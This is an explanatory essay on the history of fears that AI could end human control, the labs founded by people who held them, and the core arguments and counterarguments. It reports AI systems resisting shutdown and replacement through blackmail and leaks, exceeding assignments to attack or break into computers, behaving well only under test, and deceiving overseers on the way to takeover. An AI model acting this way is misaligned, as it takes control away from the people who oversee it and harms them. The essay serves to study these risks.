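# The belief that AI could end human control, and how it shaped the companies that built frontier AI

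## The belief, the people who held it and the companies they founded

Several founders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems believed, before starting those companies, that machines smarter than people might take control of the world or kill everyone, and then set out to build those machines. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, about ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said publicly that AI would most likely end the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Both remarks appear in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late-2024 survey in the newsletter Obsolete of what technology executives had said about AI and extinction. By then executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind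 had said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been warning of it for more than a decade.

In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, described the statement as a significant increase in coordinated concern. But the belief is much older than the companies, and long before they were founded, some people who held it also wanted to build the AI they feared.

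### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose such a risk. In *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The second half of the definition matters for AI because some of the outcomes people fear would leave humanity alive but no longer in charge.

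Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can do. A single system that could do the work of a firm's accountants and its engineers, and learn any other desk job as readily, would probably qualify. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as one that made discoveries faster than all the world's laboratories combined. A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in March 2023.

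Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a user asks a programming assistant to repair a program and it deletes a failing test instead, that is a small case of misalignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them, for instance because a system has copied itself onto computers that its owners cannot find.

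### The idea before the companies

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published the idea in June 1863. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, he applied Charles Darwin's new theory to machines. He argued that they were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power and self-regulation every day. He expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly rather than kill them, because machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Even so, he recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

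Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies computer science, cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk, but described a much faster change than the slow evolution Butler had imagined. He said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, treats this passage as the first account of a rapid takeover. Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking. In another broadcast that year he expressed little urgency, saying that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

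In the late 1950s, draughts-playing programs adjusted their own strategy using records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), concluded from this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could exceed its designer's abilities. He therefore rejected the common assurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He also concluded that a machine could act so fast that its owners would understand what it was doing only after the damage was done. If people cannot interrupt a machine, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". To illustrate this problem,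 which came to be called alignment some fifty years later, he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than can be sold.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of self-improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI ability would grow rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that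 people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Quotations of this passage often stop before that condition and usually omit the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." For years, Good believed both that humanity needed such a machine and that it could be dangerous. He had already written in 1959 that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, as Muehlhauser's timeline shows. In 1970 he warned that nobody should count on switching such a machine off, because it could arrange to have compliant operators and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made both points more starkly, writing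 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, yet people have little choice but to build them, since only a more capable civilisation can survive plagues and asteroids.

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge called the moment the Singularity because all existing models of the future would fail beyond it. More consequentially, he argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against building the machine "merely assures that someone else will get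 them first". He also doubted that people could confine a superhuman system, since a mind running a million times faster than its guards would find a way to give them advice that incidentally set it free. With prohibition and confinement both ruled out, the remaining option was to influence how superhuman intelligence began.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, its aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give it them, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It did not immediately give up on building the AI itself. Its tax filings up to 2006 gave its main purpose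 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute also changed what people in this circle thought the danger was. In a statement of its aims, it dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and said the threat was an indifferent AI that might compete with people for scarce resources they need. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now holds that its efforts failed, that extinction is the default outcome, and that all AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

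Bostrom made the subject respectable. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, partly to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a long academic treatment of how a superintelligent machine might arise and why people might fail to control it. The institute summarised the book's premise by saying that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. Much of the book had precedents. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline, found an AI that hides its growing powers until it can turn on people in the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*. Bostrom supplied a systematic argument, published by a university press, that several executives read and recommended.

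### How the idea reached the people who build AI

For most of the 1990s the discussion took place on an internet mailing list. The extropians, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, started the list in 1991, and Muehlhauser traces many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published back to it. The list was small enough for members to argue directly with the people whose ideas they were discussing. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks there debating the Singularity with Vinge and Yudkowsky. Between 2006 and 2012 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI, and the forum LessWrong grew out of them. LessWrong attracted programmers and science students who might never have joined a futurist mailing list, and it gave them a shared vocabulary.

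Over the same years MIRI helped found and run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where AI researchers met futurists and investors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a leading donor to the institute, and according to Timelines Wiki his support brought it credibility as well as money. Founders could also look for funding at the summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke there in 2010, and Thiel's investment firm was among the company's first backers.

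Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, came to the idea through Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He gave money to MIRI, which warned about advanced AI, and invested in DeepMind and later Anthropic, which were building it. With the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, he proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge on "extinction-level" risks from technology. The centre's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* introduced the proposal with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute's first large conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought together Bostrom, Musk, DeepMind's founders and university researchers, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety.

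Effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, brought a larger pool of money and recruits. It began around 2010 with a strong interest in global poverty. Part of the movement then reasoned that an existential catastrophe would prevent all later generations from living, so even slightly reducing its probability might do more good than any other use of a donation. Some members went to work at AI companies for this reason. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

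By the middle of the decade the ideas had reached people with the means to act on them. The New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reported that he had acquired "the status of a sage" among the Silicon Valley elite. Musk had tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*. Altman praised the book in his February 2015 blog post, and at the end of the post's second part he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic. A few donors, readers and friends connected almost every part of this small circle.

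### The companies

Five companies matter most to the history of the belief. Their founders started them for different reasons. People who had left OpenAI founded two of them, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

| Company | Year | Founders | Stated purpose at or near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (Google's since 2014; now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | To solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else |
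| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free of the need for profit |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | To build AI systems that are reliable, interpretable and steerable |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk with a team of AI researchers | To understand the true nature of the universe |
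| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | To build a safe superintelligence as its only product |

None of these stated purposes mentions extinction, although the last comes close. Someone who read only the companies' mission statements could miss the belief altogether, so the founders' remarks, especially the early ones, are important evidence of it.

Not every founder or employee of these companies shared the belief. One employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that people who talked about extinction were "usually" genuinely worried about it, which allows for exceptions, and a company with thousands of staff will include many who joined for the research or the salary. Believers were rare in the wider industry. Among the heads of the largest technology firms in late 2024, only Musk had said outright that AI posed an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg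 of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly accepted that AI might replace humanity and saw this as just the next step of evolution.

Some people used the term "existential risk" for a different fear. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defined it as AI harming or killing a great many people, and has emphasised misuse, in which people use an AI system as a tool to do harm. That danger is grave, but it need not involve loss of control or threaten humanity's whole future. Some believers also changed what they said. Altman said in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023 that he did not think humanity would go extinct and that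 the world was heading towards its best age yet.

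## Why machines smarter than people might end up in charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case for AI as an existential risk to two premises. People may well build a superintelligence, and they could not control it if they did. A machine of any intelligence could have any goal. If both are true, superintelligent AI endangers humanity as a whole. This version is compact, but it leaves out why a machine would acquire a harmful goal, and why it would act against people once it had one. With those steps added, the argument has five premises:

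1. Machines can exceed human cognitive ability.
2. High ability is compatible with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
4. Developers cannot yet reliably choose the goals that training produces, or check which goals it has produced.
5. A system with a large enough advantage in ability can prevail over human opposition.

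If all five hold, people could lose control of AI for good. This conclusion does not give a probability or claim that people would go extinct. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, also distinguished between the two outcomes. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without "more robust alignment", and added that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

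The usual illustration is Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. A company gives a very capable AI system the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the system ends up turning the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. The goal is deliberately trivial, to show that an AI could cause such a disaster without hating people.

### Machines can exceed human ability

Brains are physical objects that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so there is little reason to think human ability is the highest possible. Chess and Go programs overtook the best human players years ago. Müller and Cannon point out that such programs threaten nobody, because a chess program has no information about the world beyond its board. The argument therefore requires machines that outdo people at many kinds of work. Bostrom's paperclip system would have to understand wire bending, supply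 contracts, metallurgy, computer security and human behaviour.

Recent measurements suggest that machines are gaining some of this breadth. METR, an organisation that tests frontier systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at under 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, and by May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks had become too easy. By Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

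Progress is uneven, however. On the forecasting website Metaculus, AI systems were approaching the combined prediction of ordinary users in May 2026 but remained far behind the top professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, and finishing half of them is well short of doing a job. The results make the premise more plausible, but they do not show that any machine has matched people in every area.

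Some critics doubt that "smarter than people" means anything definite. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". One difficulty is that ability is not a single quantity. A system that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at forecasting has no obvious place on a scale from mouse to human to machine. This is a fair criticism of the scale, but the argument that machines might end up in charge does not need one. It requires machines to be better than people at the abilities that decide conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and they could be while remaining worse at much else.

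### Ability does not settle goals

A final goal is something that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that nearly any final goal could go with nearly any level of intelligence. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as separate axes of a graph, so that a position on one does not fix the position on the other. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to David Hume, who argued in 1738 that reason is the slave of the passions and can never produce a passion by itself. The thesis implies that developers who want a machine to have good goals must design it to have them.

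In the paperclip example, the system makes more paperclips because it gets better at chemistry and negotiation. Nothing it learns in either subject makes paperclips a worse goal by its own standard.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises in their short version of the argument, but they argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more. Orthogonality is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a machine that far exceeded people in nearly every domain should be able to do this better. It would presumably recognize that making paperclips does not justify killing everyone.

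Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at Go. People who accept the argument readily imagine the system realizing that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off, but they never imagine it realizing that killing people is bad or that it should keep its promises. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could reach the first kind of conclusion but not the second.

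In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answered that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would need some standard by which to compare them. If the paperclip system considered protecting ecosystems instead, its goal would still be paperclips, so it would judge each choice by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the old goal would nearly always lead to more. The Go-playing system could likewise consider the idea that killing is bad and reject it as false, because by its measure an outcome is bad only if it means fewer victories. Häggström replied that if a system did see that ecosystems mattered more and switched, its goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them.

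He allows exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the system adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. The system would then rewrite its own goal, because that would produce more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Under the weak version, the two can go together in at least one environment. Threats and bargains refute only the strong version. Neither version is very reassuring, since a machine that drops one goal under threat need not adopt a goal that is good for people.

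Häggström leaves open the question of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants. If such truths exist, and knowing them is enough to make any intelligent system act on them, a superintelligence might give up its goal of making paperclips. Philosophers have argued about both conditions for centuries, and it would be reckless to rely on either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic on biological grounds. It argues that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence in evolved creatures comes with values. That may be true of animals, but a company chooses what to train a machine for, and evolution may not be the only way to make minds.

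A more damaging criticism is that people treat the thesis as a reason to believe a hostile AI is likely, when it supports only the claim that one is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection, though it accepts orthogonality as an answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines are guaranteed to be moral. The criticism is correct. Almost any goal may be possible, but training does not pick goals at random, and the chance of a bad one depends on how well developers can control what training produces.

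### Why most goals favour survival and resources

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental goals, which Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists four of these instrumental goals: preserving oneself, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists.

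The paperclip system has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. It predicts how many paperclips will exist if it keeps running and how many if the company switches it off, and chooses the option with more paperclips. It has the same reason to acquire steel mills and power stations. It also has a reason to prevent its owners from giving it a new goal, such as protecting ecosystems, because it would then make few paperclips. When the owners notice that something is wrong and try to correct it, they become an obstacle to making paperclips, so the system has a reason to mislead or resist them.

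Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, rejects this reasoning. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because their ancestors competed for survival and status, but machines have no such history and would want to dominate only if somebody built the desire into them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero.

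LeCun is probably right that machines will not inherit an ape's ambitions, but instrumental convergence does not depend on an inherited drive. The paperclip system buys wire because doing so leads to more paperclips, and it resists shutdown for the same reason. It would still have that reason if its developer had left out any instinct for survival.

The reply holds only for systems that plan ahead and pursue a goal over time. A program that translates one page and stops would gain nothing from controlling a power station, and a system told to make a hundred paperclips by Friday would gain little. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that there are exceptions even among capable planners. For example, a system that deals with others might do better by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts. The danger therefore depends partly on what people choose to build. Companies now sell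 AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and so are closer to goal-pursuing planners than a translation program is. In Field's survey of 111 specialists, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Most of the respondents were academics, and only about 10% of those invited took part.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested existing models for this behaviour. They placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, gave them access to its email and let them discover that they were about to be replaced or that the company's aims conflicted with theirs. Models from every developer sometimes turned to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The experiment shows that a model can treat its replacement as an obstacle without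 being told to protect itself. Because the researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options, the results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

### Choosing and checking goals

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes those numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many repetitions, the system behaves well by the developers' measure. But several different goals could have led to the same behaviour, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's goals from its numbers.

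Things could go wrong for the paperclip company in two ways. First, it could ask for the wrong thing. It presumably wants to make paperclips at a profit and within the law, but it might score the system on the number of paperclips that a sensor counts. Swoboda and colleagues compare this mistake to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Second, even if the company chose a perfect score, the system might learn a different goal that earned the same score in training. A high sensor count always accompanied the result the company wanted during training, so the system might have learned to keep the count high. The two goals would lead to different behavior only once the system could tamper with the sensor.

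This looks out of date to many people who use AI every day. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually interpret vague requests as intended. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, as Swoboda and colleagues record. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 might take misaligned actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

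Good behaviour so far is real evidence, and it has made the crudest versions of the paperclip story hard to believe. But a system can understand what people want without having it as a goal, as fraudsters do. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. The reassuring assessment concerns models that people could still supervise. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and was one of the assessment's internal reviewers, said in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low", Manx Radio reported in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. But he was worried about superintelligence and, according to Axios, said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping one under human control.

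Some results from 2026 are less reassuring about existing models. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, conducted before its release and with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In July, OpenAI agents under test had broken into the real computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The head of one AI laboratory said the break-in had substantially increased his concern about losing control, according to Pariser's (2026) report from an AI conference, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*.

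These episodes support the claim that developers cannot yet fully control what capable systems do in pursuit of a task. They are much weaker evidence about the systems' goals. A system may exceed its instructions because it is fixed on its immediate task, and neither episode shows that a system had a lasting aim of its own, let alone one that included ruling people. But Bostrom's paperclip maker could also fairly be described as fixed on its immediate task.

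### Whether a clever machine could win

A machine with harmful goals and good reasons to resist correction is dangerous only if it can succeed. Swoboda and colleagues list the advantages a superintelligence would have over people, including strategic planning, speed, memory and persuasion. These advantages would probably let it anticipate attempts to control it and exploit weaknesses nobody else had found. It could also copy itself, so switching off one computer would do little to stop it.

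In the paperclip example, the system might cooperate while the company could still stop it. During that time it could earn money, break into other computers and persuade people to work for it, who might not know whom they were working for. By the time its purpose became obvious, it might control the factories and power supplies anyone would need to stop it.

The physical world limits all of this. However fast a machine thinks, it has to wait for concrete to set and for some experiments to finish. To build factories, it must obtain land, materials and workers from people who can refuse. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalled that a man now famous in Silicon Valley had pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Narayanan argued that AI's effects, good or bad, will take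 decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a rise in AI ability and its effects on the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect supervising it to become a growing share of human work.

The bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt that a machine could conquer the world within hours, but they are less of an obstacle to a slower loss of control. Many of them, such as regulation, legal liability and the effort of fitting a new tool into an old business, slow down people who want to use AI lawfully and profitably. A system that broke the law would escape some of those delays, and it could use computers, money and people already in place. People might also voluntarily hand over more and more control because the system ran their affairs better than they did. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim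 to a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They say that progress will not necessarily stop there and that they do not know what comes after it.

This premise has the least direct evidence of the five. No AI system has prevailed over people who were determined to stop it, and a model's ability to break into a computer does not show that it could keep control of a country. The case rests on analogies, such as Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, and on the absence of any known limit that would always keep the advantage with humans. No one knows how large an advantage AI would need to end up in charge.

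### The intelligence explosion

None of the five premises requires AI ability to grow suddenly, but many people treat Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, as central to the argument. Swoboda and colleagues include it as one of their steps. An explosion would make the argument more alarming because it could turn a small machine advantage into a huge one before people could react, and they might not get a second chance to choose the machine's goals.

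If human researchers instead improved AI gradually over thirty years, machines would still eventually exceed human ability, and most goals would still give them a reason to resist shutdown. People would have more warnings and more time to learn how to choose a machine's goals, which might well save them, but slow progress by itself would not solve the problem. The paperclip system could be just as dangerous if it reached its final ability through a hundred modest upgrades. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares gradual growth to ordinary climate change and an intelligence explosion to a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

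In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was generally sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, according to Yampolskiy. The question is now partly one of measurement, because AI systems do some of the work of building AI systems. Hubinger said in September 2026 that this was happening "faster than we thought", according to Manx Radio. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *The newsletter at a glance*, summarise two case studies published that summer as early evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they worked on rejected both results. Hubinger could still be right, since writing the code for an experiment is easier to automate than deciding which experiment is worth doing.

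Belief in an intelligence explosion mainly affects how soon people expect the danger. Someone who expects an explosion soon may think humans could lose control within a few years, while someone who accepts the five premises but expects slow progress can believe in the same danger and think it is a generation away.

### Why the probabilities are judgements

Several developers have estimated the danger. In 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both remarks and calls such figures researchers' guesses. In 2025, Amodei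 told Axios that the chance of things going "really, really badly" was 25%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

These figures measure different things. Legg and Hubinger were estimating the chance of extinction, while Amodei was estimating the chance of a civilisational catastrophe, which could include misuse and need not kill everyone. Legg's estimate covers a period that starts when human-level AI arrives, Hubinger's covers one that started when he wrote, and Amodei gave no deadline. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore be a poor way to judge how much they agree. Even Amodei's change from "10 to 25" to 25 may reflect a different question as much as a change of mind.

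In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain why nobody can check such figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar species that built a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory connects the properties of an AI system to the probability that people lose control of it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record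 of predicting events) gave 0.38%.

A forecaster's good record on other questions would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates every risk below 1%, yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of the two was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then spend their days with colleagues who agree.

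The same lack of evidence counts against confident reassurance. LeCun's figure of effectively zero isn't based on a record of past cases either, and a danger that nobody can measure may still be large. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

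Part of the spread comes from the structure of the argument. Yampolskiy records an objection from Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, that such scenarios require a long series of events and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. If someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 80%, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. At 95% each it is about 77%, and at 50% each about 3%. Modest disagreements about single steps thus become large disagreements about the whole. Shermer's objection is limited because harm can also come by other routes. Yampolskiy gives the example of a person who builds a dangerous AI on purpose, in which case it hardly matters whether developers can choose a system's goals.

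Forecasters may eventually be able to check their predictions about smaller AI disasters, whereas waiting to see whether everyone dies would teach them little. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Events at the lower end of the range would show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

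## The Terminator, The Matrix and the scenarios researchers describe

The premises about why machines might end up in charge do not specify what losing control would look like. The best-known depictions are two films, *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Each contains part of the argument, along with much that the argument does not need.

### What happens in the films

In *The Terminator*, a company builds a computer network called Skynet to run American defence. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war that kills most of them. By 2029 the survivors have almost beaten its machines, so it sends a Terminator, a robot covered in human flesh, back to 1984 to kill the waitress whose son will lead the resistance. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains how the war began. Skynet takes over strategic defence from human commanders on 4 August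 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back at the United States.

In both the sequel and the researchers' argument, people give a machine control of something vital, try to shut it down when it alarms them, and find that it can stop them. But a machine would not have to hate people or be conscious to do this, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. It would not need humanoid robots either. The director, James Cameron, got the idea for his robot from a fever dream about a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion with kitchen knives.

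In *The Matrix*, the computer hacker Neo discovers that his city is a simulation and that the year is really about 2199. Humanity lost a war against intelligent machines in the twenty-first century. People had blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines grew humans in pods and harvested electricity from their bodies, using the simulation to keep them calm.

The Matrix and the argument that AI could end human control both include a failed attempt to cut the machines' power and people who depend completely on systems they do not control. Most of the film's captives don't know that they have lost. The film's machines use human bodies as a source of power, but bodies give back less energy than it takes to feed them, and the argument does not require machines to have any use for them. People would be in more danger if they were useless to a machine, because they would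 still occupy land and consume energy, and might try to switch it off.

### Sudden takeover by one system

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises scenarios of gradual AI takeover, counts Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2008 work by Yudkowsky among the conventional accounts of a rapid takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual takeover scenario before proposing a different one. In the usual scenario, a system with harmful goals becomes much more capable, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. It may deceive people for a time by behaving as they wish. Then it acts abruptly to secure a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

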